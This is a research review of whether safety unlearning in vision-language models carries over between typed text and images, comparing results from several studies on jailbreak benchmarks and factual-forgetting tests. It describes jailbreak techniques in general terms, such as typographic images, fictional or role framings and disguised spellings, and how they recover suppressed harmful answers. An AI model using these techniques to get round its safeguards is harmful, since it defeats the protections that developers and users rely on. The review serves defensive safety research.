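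The comparison between text and pairs is informative because both use the same question and the same answer to forget, and differ only in whether the model gets a caption or a picture. Yao and colleagues explain the advantage of text by noting that the unwanted behaviour is also text, written by the model. A caption states what makes the request dangerous in words, which is also where the model has to change, whereas with a picture the model must first extract that content from the pixels.

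The result for images alone is harder to interpret. These examples had no specific question, so the answer to forget was a neutral three-sentence description of the picture. The training therefore discouraged the model from describing the picture rather than from giving a harmful answer about it. A poor result was likely even if images can be useful for unlearning.

Text was the best single form, but after unlearning with 1,000 text examples, the model still gave relevant answers to 41 per cent of the unsafe questions. Adding 500 pairs reduced the figure to 2.5 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, since each example adds an update, but results on a second dataset suggest that the mixture itself matters. There, the model classified the harmfulness of memes about COVID-19, and unlearning was meant to remove this ability for a chosen group of memes. After unlearning with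 250 examples of any single form, the model still classified between 71 and 81 per cent of the group correctly. With 50 pairs and 150 texts, a smaller total, accuracy fell to 23 per cent.

Yao and colleagues used this to build ModRoute, a method that chooses a form for each example during training. It scores an example by how strongly its loss responds to small changes in the picture:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial v_{ik}}\right|$$

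where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{im}$ are the values that make up its picture. The highest-scoring examples become captions and the rest remain pairs. It may seem odd to remove the picture exactly where it has the most influence, but Yao and colleagues reason that unlearning through those pictures would do the most damage to ordinary vision.

When ModRoute converted half the examples to captions, the model refused or sidestepped 97.6 per cent of unsafe questions, compared with 46.3 per cent when every example was converted. The choice of examples also mattered. Over five runs, a combined score for forgetting and usefulness averaged 0.81 with ModRoute and 0.56 when a random half was converted. However, the protection also raised the share of safe questions that the model refused or answered irrelevantly, from 10.6 to 30.5 per cent.

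These text-only results look much weaker than those of Chakraborty and colleagues, but the two measures differ. Yao and colleagues count any relevant answer to an unsafe question as a failure, even if a safety classifier would judge it safe. Their NPO objective also has no term that trains the model to refuse, and such a term may account for much of the earlier study's stronger results. They limit their conclusion to behaviour that words can express. A caption may leave out what identifies a face or an artist's style, so unlearning such things may require images.

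### Did the models need to look at the pictures?

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler explanation of why text training seems to protect against images. In many image-safety tests, the typed question already reveals the danger. On JailbreakV's plain requests, a version of Llama Guard judged 65.4 per cent of the picture-and-question pairs unsafe, and 65.0 per cent were also judged unsafe from the question alone. A model trained on text can refuse nearly all of the unsafe pairs without using the picture, so a low attack success rate does not show that unlearning has carried over to images.

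This weakens the miniJailbreakV result, since that set comes from the same collection. It weakens the Jailbreak in Pieces result less, because that set's instructions don't name the dangerous object and leave the picture to show it. However, some of those instructions would sound suspicious with any picture, and Hu and colleagues did not test the set for leakage.

To remove the leak, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,241 pairs in which the question is innocuous by itself and dangerous only with the picture. LLaVA-1.5 responded safely, with a refusal or a warning, to 6.6 per cent of them. A variant of text unlearning raised this to 11.7 per cent and text fine-tuning to 14.0 per cent. Three methods that trained on pictures and text reached between 21.3 and 35.5 per cent, but the best two used 30,000 examples that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, so the comparison again varies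 the amount of data as well as the modality. Text training worked better on Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model. Fine-tuning on text alone raised its safety rate from 13.8 to 67.4 per cent, while fine-tuning on pictures and text reached 78.4 per cent. A model that interprets images well may be able to apply to them most of what it learned about danger from text, but this experiment used refusal training, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat it with unlearning.

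Hu and colleagues also reran the text unlearning of Chakraborty and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5. The resulting model responded safely to 90 to 100 per cent of requests in the older, leaky tests, but it was nearly useless, repeating itself and scoring zero on two general tests of visual ability. Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such collapse, and their model's long answers remained almost as varied as before. The difference may come from the training settings, since gradient ascent can ruin a model if it runs slightly too long. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on text was almost as safe on the leaky tests and kept the model's abilities largely intact. This matters for the bottleneck argument because Chakraborty and colleagues report no automated results for fine-tuning on text. Without that baseline, their low attack rates could be due to good text data as much as to unlearning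 itself.

### Does unlearning hold up better than fine-tuning?

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, provides better evidence that unlearning adds something beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning on VLGuard teaches a shortcut. One question word opens more than 80 per cent of the safe questions in the dataset, and another opens only unsafe ones, so a model can learn to refuse according to the first word. They reworded the test questions to reverse this cue and compared ordinary fine-tuning with two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, adapted to vision-language models. The figures are percentages for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters.

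| Training | Unsafe requests answered | The same, reworded | Safe questions refused | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

Each unsafe request had three reworded versions, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked, so some of the rise comes from having more attempts. But the extra attempts can't explain why the fine-tuned model deteriorated so much more than the unlearned ones. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern. Unlearning had a smaller advantage on FigStep, where rewording raised the attack success rate from 0 to 20 per cent after fine-tuning and from 4 to 10 per cent after RMU.

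Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the absence of refusal labels. NPO and RMU push the model away from its usual response to unsafe material without supplying a stock refusal, so the model has no refusal to associate with the opening word. However, the three-term loss of Chakraborty and colleagues contains a fixed refusal. By this reasoning, a model trained with it could learn the same kind of shortcut if the training text had a similar bias, so the robustness of NPO and RMU may not carry over.

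Before the unsafe requests were reworded, 94 per cent of the RMU model's replies to them were irrelevant and under 5 per cent were refusals, whereas the fine-tuned model almost always refused. Both kinds of reply deny the attacker an answer. But Arditi and Chughtai edited the activations of a text model that wrote similar gibberish and partly recovered the hidden knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested rewording and optimised text suffixes, but did not try to restore the behaviour by retraining or by editing activations. Their results show that unlearning resists changes of wording better than fine-tuning does, which could be true even if the behaviour was only suppressed. They also unlearned from pictures and text together, so their results support choosing unlearning over fine-tuning but provide little evidence about whether text alone would have been enough.

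### What the bottleneck argument needs

The bottleneck argument would be conclusive if the backbone could no longer write a harmful answer from any starting point. Text unlearning has a narrower aim, because its training never includes image vectors. Whether it protects against a harmful picture therefore depends on how close the picture brings the backbone to the states that the training text produced, and on how far the unlearning extends around those states.

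A shared backbone makes both conditions possible but doesn't guarantee them. Models with refusal-trained backbones had the same bottleneck, yet images still elicited harmful answers from them. The drop on Jailbreak in Pieces suggests that both conditions largely held for two LLaVA models and one style of attack. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or speech, and that they tested only a limited range of image attacks. They also leave open whether text unlearning can withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker optimises to produce a chosen output. These could be the hardest case for the argument because the attacker can search directly for image vectors that the unlearning did not affect.

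## Does harmful behaviour return when the request comes through another kind of input?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested text unlearning against image attacks on two closely related models, but did not test whether unlearning on images protects against typed requests. Balaji and colleagues tested both directions on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. They conclude that unlearning transfers only partly between modalities, and that putting the request in a picture lets an attacker recover most of what text unlearning suppressed. Their results are good evidence that the unlearning was incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the change of modality defeated it.

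### The two directions

For text unlearning, Balaji and colleagues trained each model on 1,500 harmful requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on 750 other typed requests and 500 typographic images from FigStep. For image unlearning, they trained each model on 1,500 attacks from JailbreakV, then tested it on 1,000 more from that collection and 72 typed requests they wrote themselves. Those typed requests covered 12 harmful topics that also appear in JailbreakV, each in six styles, from blunt questions to academic and fictional framings.

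In another test, Balaji and colleagues reused the text-unlearned models without further training and showed them a new set of typographic images they had made in 11 styles. Some state the request plainly, while others place it in a story, assign the model a role, use another language, disguise the spelling or encode the text.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after unlearning. The classifier is Llama Guard 4, and "matching" is refusal-string matching.

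| Unlearned on | Tested on | Judge | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Typed requests | Classifier | 10.7 → 0.0 | 22.5 → 1.1 | 32.8 → 0.3 |
| Text | Typed requests | Matching | 58.0 → 2.0 | 88.7 → 7.4 | 87.5 → 4.1 |
| Text | FigStep images | Classifier | 33.8 → 0.4 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Text | FigStep images | Matching | 85.6 → 0.9 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 92.6 → 0.0 |
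| Text | Varied typographic images | Classifier | ? → 16.3 | ? → 19.2 | ? → 39.4 |
| Text | Varied typographic images | Matching | ? → 69.2 | ? → 57.7 | ? → 64.4 |
| Images | JailbreakV attacks | Classifier | 51.1 → 2.4 | 26.9 → 1.2 | 28.5 → 7.9 |
| Images | JailbreakV attacks | Matching | 64.1 → 0.3 | 90.1 → 0.7 | 76.5 → 0.0 |
| Images | Typed requests | Classifier | 36.1 → 13.9 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 31.9 → 9.7 |
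| Images | Typed requests | Matching | 73.6 → 40.3 | 95.2 → 3.1 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

On FigStep, text unlearning worked about as well as it did on typed requests, and both judges put every model's rate of harmful answers below 5 per cent. For LLaVA, this agrees with the earlier finding of Chakraborty and colleagues. The IDEFICS result is less informative because, according to the classifier, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.3 per cent of the FigStep images before any unlearning, which left almost nothing to suppress. IDEFICS also seldom refused the requests, so it may have been unable to read the images, or may have read them and rambled.

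The success rate could also be low because the model refuses too much. After text unlearning, every IDEFICS reply to a FigStep image contained a refusal phrase. Balaji and colleagues did not test whether the text-unlearned models still answered harmless questions about pictures. They checked usefulness on TruthfulQA, but the original models had scored only 3 to 10.5 per cent, so the scores could not fall far even if unlearning had damaged the models.

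### How much gets through to text?

Unlearning with images left more harmful behaviour in response to typed requests. These still succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time for LLaVA, 9.7 per cent for IDEFICS and 2.8 per cent for InstructBLIP, as measured by the classifier. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' connectors, and find that unlearning transferred best in InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former.

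These percentages correspond to ten, seven and two responses out of 72. The table gives their 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated using Wilson's method, which suits small counts.

| Model | Responses flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 of 72 | 13.9% | 8–24% |
| IDEFICS | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 5–19% |
| InstructBLIP | 2 of 72 | 2.8% | 1–10% |

The intervals for LLaVA and IDEFICS overlap so much that the test can't rank the two models. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat the 72 requests as independent when the requests cover only 12 topics. A model that fails on one request about a topic is likely to fail on others about the same topic. Refusal matching separates InstructBLIP from the other two models much more clearly, but it also has problems.

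Training the same model twice can also give different results. In a separate experiment on which components to train, Balaji and colleagues again unlearned from JailbreakV with only the backbone trainable. This appears to repeat their main experiment, since the data and starting scores are the same. The results for InstructBLIP hardly changed, and LLaVA's rate rose slightly, from 13.9 to 16.7 per cent. For IDEFICS, however, the classifier's rate fell from 9.7 to 1.4 per cent and the matching rate from 31.9 to 4.2 per cent. The second IDEFICS model also scored higher on ordinary questions about pictures, at 28.5 per cent compared with 11.5. IDEFICS therefore belongs with LLaVA on the first run's figures, but with InstructBLIP, as a model with strong transfer, on the second's. If both runs used the same settings, chance in training can matter more than the differences between connectors.

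Harmful replies to typed requests after image unlearning do not by themselves show that the unlearning failed to transfer from images to text. Balaji and colleagues write that image unlearning cut the success rate on JailbreakV below 1 per cent in all three models, but this is true only when success is measured by refusal matching. The classifier still flagged 7.9 per cent of IDEFICS's replies on JailbreakV, even though the model had been trained on that kind of input. Its rate on typed requests was only slightly higher, at 9.7 per cent, so most of the remaining harmful behaviour may reflect incomplete unlearning in general. LLaVA is a clearer case of weak transfer, with rates of 2.4 per cent on JailbreakV and 13.9 per cent on typed requests.

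The image training also included text, because JailbreakV pairs each picture with a typed question. *VLSBench* found that for JailbreakV's plain requests, the question alone usually revealed the danger. A model trained on such pairs can learn to refuse harmful wording without using the picture, so some of the protection against typed requests may have come from text in the training data. Measuring transfer from images alone would have required harmless typed questions, with the danger only in the picture.

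### Why the two judges disagree

The judges' results differ most on the varied typographic images. LLaVA failed to refuse 69.2 per cent of them, but the classifier flagged only 16.3 per cent of its replies as unsafe. About half of the replies were therefore neither refusals nor flagged as unsafe, and any estimate of how much harmful behaviour an attacker can get depends on how those replies are counted.

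Some of the apparent return of harmful behaviour may be nonsense replies, which refusal matching counts as successful attacks. Balaji and colleagues give examples of LLaVA's replies to typed requests after their remedy, CrossInf. In one, the model repeated the question seven times, and in another it repeatedly wrote that it did not understand. None of these replies would help an attacker, and the classifier labelled them safe. The varied images probably produced many such replies, because some contain encoded or disguised text that a small model may not be able to read.

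Matching can also miss harmful answers. The list includes single words such as "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous", so an answer that gives instructions along with a safety warning counts as a refusal. This happened with IDEFICS on JailbreakV, where all 1,000 replies contained a listed phrase but the classifier flagged about 79 of them.

The classifier's main weakness is that it misses unsafe answers. In the human evaluation, it missed about half of them overall and 74 per cent of those from unlearned models. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to subtle partial compliance in their results section, but in their limitations section they attribute it to repetitive, broken refusals that the classifier labels safe. Only the first explanation fits their procedure, because the annotators were told to label broken or nonsensical replies safe too. In one example, the classifier labelled a reply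 to a request framed as fiction as safe, but all three annotators labelled it unsafe.

The human labels can give a rough correction. If a judge flags a share $f$ of replies, a share $P$ of those flags is right, and the judge catches a share $R$ of all unsafe replies, then the true share of unsafe replies is

$$u = \frac{f \cdot P}{R}$$

$P$ was 0.90 and $R$ was 0.51 for the classifier, compared with 0.69 and 0.72 for refusal matching. We used these values to estimate the share of unsafe responses to the varied typographic images. The estimates for IDEFICS are fairly close, at 70 per cent from the classifier and 62 per cent from matching, but they are 34 and 55 per cent for InstructBLIP and 29 and 66 per cent for LLaVA. The two estimates should agree if the error rates applied to this test, so for LLaVA at least one judge must have had different error rates here than in the human evaluation.

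The 74 per cent miss rate can't apply everywhere either. If the classifier had caught only 26 per cent of IDEFICS's unsafe replies, the formula would give an unsafe share of 136 per cent. The miss rate for that model must have been lower, unless the classifier also raised far more false alarms than usual.

Balaji and colleagues say the human evaluation confirms that the behaviour recovered by typographic images was truly unsafe, but the published labels can't confirm this because they pool replies from several safety tests and give no separate rate for the typographic set. The labels do support the broader finding that unlearning reduced harmful answers. Human-judged attack success fell by about 36 percentage points, and counting borderline replies as safe, unsafe or neither made little difference. The three annotators chose the same label for 111 of the 175 replies they all labelled. Their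 agreement on whether a reply was safe or unsafe was substantial (Fleiss's kappa of 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

### What the varied images can show

Balaji and colleagues found that unlearned models failed to refuse 58 to 69 per cent of the pictures used in typographic attacks. Their headline claim is that the attacks recovered this share of the harmful behaviours that unlearning had suppressed. A request counts as a recovered behaviour only if the original model answered it and the unlearned model refuses it in text but answers it as a picture. The study measured only the last of these three conditions. It does not report how the models responded to the varied images before unlearning, or to the same requests in typed form at any stage.

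The FigStep results make the missing text version especially important. FigStep and the new set both consist of typographic images, so modality can't explain why the text-unlearned models refused almost all of one and fewer than half of the other. The sets differ in wording, layout and style of request. Balaji and colleagues built the new set to add stylistic variety, and matched its topics to the unlearning data so that any failures would reflect style rather than unfamiliar topics.

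Several of the styles might well get past text unlearning even when typed. The forget set consisted mostly of ordinary requests, and unlearning in one language often fails to carry over to another, even in a text-only model. Fictional framings and disguised spellings have long been used to get around refusal training. On the other hand, the model may be unable to understand the encoded and disguised requests in any modality. Balaji and colleagues report only totals, but results for each style would help to separate these cases. If the models refused the plainly worded pictures but not the others, the problem would lie mainly in style.

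The IDEFICS results are the strongest evidence that the choice of test set matters. The classifier found harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of FigStep images before unlearning and to 39.4 per cent of the varied images after it. Unlearning is unlikely to have made the model more harmful, so the varied images would probably have drawn far more harmful answers than FigStep even before unlearning. The original model might have given harmful answers to even more of the varied images, in which case unlearning helped, or to about as many, in which case it had no effect on these requests.

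The number of pictures is uncertain too. Balaji and colleagues report 90, but no whole number of responses out of 90 gives five of the six rates for the text-unlearned models. All six rates are possible with 104 pictures.

| Model | Not refused | Out of 104 | Flagged by classifier | Out of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 72 | 16.3% | 17 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 60 | 19.2% | 20 |
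| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 67 | 39.4% | 41 |

Most likely, the set grew and the description was not updated. InstructBLIP's matching rates on the typed requests, 95.2 and 3.1 per cent, also don't correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 72. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding. With 104 pictures, the 95 per cent interval for the classifier's rate runs from 10 to 25 per cent for LLaVA and from 31 to 49 per cent for IDEFICS.

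Adding variety may also change which direction of transfer looks weaker. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over better from text to images than from images to text. They base this on FigStep, which has a single visual style, and on 72 typed requests in six styles. When the test images are varied as well, the text-unlearned models do worse on images than the image-unlearned models do on text, for all three models and both judges. For InstructBLIP, the classifier's rates are 19.2 per cent for the text-unlearned model on images and 2.8 per cent for the image-unlearned model on text. The reported asymmetry therefore depends on an uneven comparison. The requests and the training data still differ between the two directions, so we can't conclude from these figures that images are the better place to unlearn.

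Whether style or modality is responsible, the result is serious for a developer. Someone with only query access could get answers that the classifier flagged as harmful from about one picture in six in the best case and two in five in the worst. Most of these flags are probably right, because the classifier rarely flagged harmless answers in the human evaluation. A developer who claimed, based on FigStep results, that text unlearning had made the model safe for typographic images would be wrong. If the problem is style, a more varied set of text requests might fix it, but a true modality gap might need training on images.

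### Do pictures beat text before any unlearning?

To credit the picture with recovering behaviour, researchers would need to put the same requests to the same model in both forms, before and after unlearning. If $a$ is the attack success rate, the effect of interest is

$$D = \big(a_{\text{image}}^{\text{after}} - a_{\text{text}}^{\text{after}}\big) - \big(a_{\text{image}}^{\text{before}} - a_{\text{text}}^{\text{before}}\big)$$

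The first bracket shows whether pictures work better than typed requests against the unlearned model. The second removes any advantage pictures already had before unlearning. For the varied set, Balaji and colleagues report only one of the four rates. Two studies of models without unlearning suggest that the second bracket can be far from zero, and can be positive or negative depending on the model and the requests.

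Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, compared ways of presenting requests from MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 kinds of harm. Putting the full instruction in a picture raised the attack success rate by 11.6 percentage points over text alone, averaged over a Qwen, an InternVL and a LLaVA model. They also compared the full-instruction picture with existing image attacks that showed only a key phrase or a related scene. Across all these comparisons, the full-instruction picture succeeded more often in 126 of 156 cases, and LLaVA showed the largest average increase, at 9.3 points. Even if unlearning had affected pictures and text equally, an advantage of this size would explain some of the gap between them in an unlearned LLaVA model.

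*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found the opposite in two commercial models. The study gave four models the same 1,000 adversarial requests as typed text and as images of black words on a white background, in 12 font sizes. The table shows the success rate for typed text and for the most successful font size.

| Model | Typed text | Best picture |
|---|---|---|
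| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Many of these requests were jailbreaks that other researchers had developed for text, which gives text an advantage. Nearly a quarter contained character strings that an algorithm had optimised to defeat language models, and on these GPT-4o's rate fell from 76.4 per cent in text to 4.9 per cent in pictures. The difference doesn't come only from such strings, because Claude's rate also fell, from 42.8 to 21.0 per cent, on the larger group of jailbreak prompts that did not come from an automated attack method.

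In the same experiment, attacks succeeded less often when the text in the images was harder to read. Attacks on Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time with letters six pixels high and 67.9 per cent with letters eight pixels high. Heavy blurring cut the success rate against Claude from 18.0 to 0.7 per cent. A model unlearned on text that appears safe when tested with small or blurred typographic images might therefore be failing to read them, and a larger font could reverse the result. A harmless reading test on the same images would detect this.

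### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS all date from 2023, and newer models read images far better. Unlearning might transfer better to images if newer models represent words in a picture more like typed words. But some attacks that would have failed because an older model misread the picture could also now work.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B for this problem. They trained the models to label one set of memes as hateful or not, and another set, about COVID-19, as not harmful, somewhat harmful or very harmful. They then made the backbone forget a group of memes from each set, using only the memes' text. They report that the models often classified the forgotten memes correctly again when shown the pictures. This resembles the recovery that Balaji and colleagues describe, but the task is to label content,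 not to comply with a request. A meme's picture also carries information that its caption lacks, so a model might label the meme correctly by judging the picture afresh, without recovering anything it had forgotten.

Liu and colleagues' detailed results are mixed. They also applied three standard unlearning methods to the whole model, with pictures included. On the hateful memes, after NPO, InternVL3 correctly classified 39 per cent of the forgotten group from text and 73 per cent with pictures. RMU and a form of gradient ascent showed smaller gaps in the same direction. On the COVID-19 memes the gap reversed, with about 35 per cent correct from text and 9 per cent with pictures after NPO. However, accuracy on the retained memes had also dropped to 23 per cent with pictures, so the model was probably damaged. The Qwen figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports nearly the same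 numbers as text results in one place and image results in another.

Yao and colleagues found a more encouraging result for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, when they compared unlearning from captions with unlearning from pictures. After unlearning from VLGuard with every picture replaced by a caption, the model refused or gave an irrelevant reply to 89.9 per cent of unsafe requests that included a picture. After unlearning from the original pairs of pictures and questions, the figure was only 65.1 per cent. Both versions left ordinary use nearly intact, with refusals or irrelevant replies to at most 1.4 per cent of safe questions. Captions had also worked better than pictures for LLaVA-1.5, though both percentages were much lower.

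A model also cannot do well on this kind of data just by spotting dangerous wording. When Yao and colleagues had a language model check the unsafe examples in the forget set, it classified the typed question as harmless in more than 70 per cent of them. If the test questions are similar, the unlearned model must have applied what it learned from captions to many of the pictures. But there is no figure for Qwen3-VL-4B before unlearning, and as a newer model it may already have refused many of these requests. After unlearning, it still gave relevant answers to about one unsafe request in ten, and Yao and colleagues did not test it on typographic images.

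## Do forgotten facts come back when the question uses a picture?

Factual questions mostly avoid the problems of style and judging that complicate results for harmful requests. For example, the question of where Taylor Swift was born has one right answer, and a researcher can ask it by naming her or by showing her picture and asking where "the person in the image" was born.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark, UNLINK-VL, on this idea. They chose 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, countries, films and albums, and kept only those that two families of models recognised both by name and by picture. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and the models already knew them from pretraining. Each entity has one picture for unlearning and another for testing, so a model can't do well just by reacting to a photograph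 from unlearning. The test has 11,906 questions about the target entities and 20,351 about 500 related entities that the model should still know.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods. Gradient ascent and NPO make true passages about the target less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a false version of each passage to the true one, and refusal training teaches it to answer "I don't know". They ran each method on all the model's weights and again with low-rank adapters. In each case they unlearned from either typed passages or the same passages with a picture in place of the name, then tested every resulting model on typed questions and questions with a picture. The facts are the same throughout, whereas the requests differed between Balaji and colleagues' two directions.

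### One model in detail

The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after NPO on all its weights.

| Unlearned from | Asked by | Target facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Name | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.3 → 67.4 |
| Text | Picture | 82.6 → 71.0 | 80.8 → 68.9 |
| Pictures | Picture | 82.6 → 45.2 | 80.8 → 66.1 |
| Pictures | Name | 85.1 → 62.9 | 82.3 → 69.8 |

The starting scores differ slightly between names and pictures, so the fairer comparison is the relative drop:

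$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

After text unlearning, this drop was 41.5 per cent when the question gave the name and 14.0 per cent when it showed a picture. A developer who tested only with names would have overestimated forgetting on picture questions by a factor of about three. In an example from Liu and colleagues, when the question named Taylor Swift, this model replied that it didn't know exactly where she was born, but when shown her picture, it correctly answered "West Reading".

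Even the 14 per cent overstates how well text unlearning worked on picture questions, because accuracy on the facts the model was supposed to retain fell slightly more (11.9 points) than accuracy on the target facts (11.6 points). On questions that gave the name, the targets lost 35.3 points and the retained facts 14.9, so most of the unintended loss carried over to pictures but the extra loss on the targets did not.

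### Do the other methods do better?

A simple way to separate targeted forgetting from collateral damage is to subtract the loss on retained facts from the loss on target facts:

$$S = \big(F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where $F$ is accuracy on the target facts and $R$ is accuracy on the retained ones, both in the same modality. A value near zero means that the targets suffered no more than their neighbours. The table gives $S$ in percentage points for every method on Qwen3-VL-8B, calculated from the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

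| Method | Weights trained | Text unlearning, asked by name | Text unlearning, asked by picture | Picture unlearning, asked by picture | Picture unlearning, asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 10.9 | −8.6 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Adapters | 7.0 | −4.4 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| DPO | All | 15.5 | −1.1 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| DPO | Adapters | 11.4 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| NPO | All | 20.4 | −0.3 | 22.7 | 9.7 |
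| NPO | Adapters | 14.6 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Refusal training | All | 20.0 | 0.9 | 22.9 | 10.9 |
| Refusal training | Adapters | 14.4 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

After text unlearning, when questions used a picture, the models lost no more points on the target facts than on the retained facts in four of the eight cases. In the other four, they lost 0.9 to 2.6 points more on the target facts. This gap was much larger, at 11 to 20 points, when the same models were given the name instead.

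Gradient ascent harmed other facts more than the ones it targeted, for no obvious reason. Part of the explanation may be that the retained questions are easier to disturb, in which case $S$ understates the targeted forgetting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same retained questions appear in the columns for picture unlearning, where $S$ is clearly positive for most methods.

Picture unlearning carried over to questions by name much better than text unlearning carried over to pictures. For DPO, NPO and refusal training, roughly half of the selective effect survived the change. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, finding that switching to the other modality reduced relative forgetting by an average of 21.2 points for text unlearning and 12.2 for picture unlearning. This asymmetry is the opposite of the one Balaji and colleagues reported for harmful behaviour, perhaps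 because a typographic image contains the whole request, whereas a portrait only shows whom the question is about.

The gap remained in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Text unlearning with NPO and adapters reduced accuracy on the target facts by a relative 24.4 per cent when the question gave the name and 8.3 per cent when it used a picture. Across the four methods, $S$ ranged from −5.2 to 1.8 on picture questions after text unlearning, and from 1.6 to 8.6 in the reverse direction.

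Refusal training is a useful comparison because it isn't meant to remove anything from the model. Chakraborty and colleagues expected unlearning to carry over to images better than refusal training does, but the UNLINK-VL results don't support this for facts. Refusal training carried over to pictures about as well as NPO did, and better than gradient ascent.

### Is it the picture or just the change?

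Rewording a question can also undo unlearning, so the picture might matter only because it makes the question different from the training text. To test this, Liu and colleagues paraphrased all the target questions. For the model that had unlearned from text with full NPO, the paraphrases reduced the relative drop from 41.5 to 32.2 per cent. Using a picture and leaving the rest of the question unchanged reduced it to 14.0 per cent. The change of modality itself therefore seems to matter, though a cleverer rewording might have recovered more.

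Two-step questions provide separate evidence that the facts were still in the model. One might ask which state contains Taylor Swift's birthplace, which requires the model to work out the birthplace first. Before unlearning, the model answered 69.7 per cent of these correctly, compared with 85.1 per cent of direct questions that gave the name. After text unlearning with full NPO, it did slightly better on the two-step questions, with 53.1 per cent correct compared with 49.8 per cent. A model that had lost the first fact should have done worse on two-step questions than on direct ones, unless it had another way to reach the answer. However, a model can sometimes guess the state without knowing the town, and the two sets of questions cover different facts.

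### Forgetting the face but not the fact

UNLINK-VL suggests that developers should unlearn from pictures, because the forgetting then carries over to text at least in part. But in *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that it may not carry over at all. Like UNLINK-VL, they used Qwen3-VL-8B and facts from pretraining, in this case facts about 500 public figures. Each question in their forget set comes with a picture of the person, and they tested the same facts with and without it.

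The task had three versions. In complete unlearning, the model had to forget everything about 30 per cent of the people. In selective unlearning, it had to forget sensitive facts, such as illnesses and legal trouble, and keep the rest. In personalised unlearning, the facts to forget differed from person to person, because three language models had each selected what that person would probably want removed. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy in per cent for gradient difference, a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

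| Task | Targets by picture | Targets by name | Retained facts by picture | Retained facts by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 62.7 | 62.3 → 64.6 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 65.4 |
| Personalised | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 | 61.2 → 64.8 | 63.1 → 65.5 |

After complete unlearning, the model seemed to have forgotten the targets when asked about them by picture, and it did no worse on the people it was meant to remember. When asked by name, it knew the targets as well as before. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, with its score on the targets falling from 62.7 to 10.7 per cent by picture but staying near 63 per cent by name. Guang and colleagues conclude that the unlearning had mostly suppressed visual identity. A model that has to forget everything about some people and nothing about others can meet the training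 objective by no longer recognising certain faces, without losing the facts about those people.

New photographs of the same people partly reversed even this forgetting. They raised the overlap between Gemma3-12B's written answers and the correct ones to about three and a half times its level after unlearning. That would bring it to around 0.35, compared with 0.64 before unlearning, so some of the forgetting was tied to particular photographs.

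Selective unlearning rules out this shortcut, because the model must keep answering other questions about the same face. Accuracy on the sensitive facts then fell by about 30 points, whether the question used a picture or a name. Guang and colleagues take this as a better sign that the facts themselves are being forgotten, but the targeted facts are all of a recognisable type, so the model could instead learn to avoid questions about illness and scandal for anyone, with or without a picture. The personalised results are consistent with this. When neither the face nor the topic separated the targeted facts from the rest, accuracy on them fell by only 4 to 5 points. Adding a loss term that made each person's targeted facts less likely than the same person's retained ones lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent by picture and 32.3 per cent by name.

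This may also help explain why picture unlearning carried over to text in UNLINK-VL and not here. Liu and colleagues describe training data that contain only facts to forget. Gradient difference also trains on pictures of people to remember, which teaches the model directly that the face is what matters. No single experiment has tested the difference between the two benchmarks, so this remains a guess.

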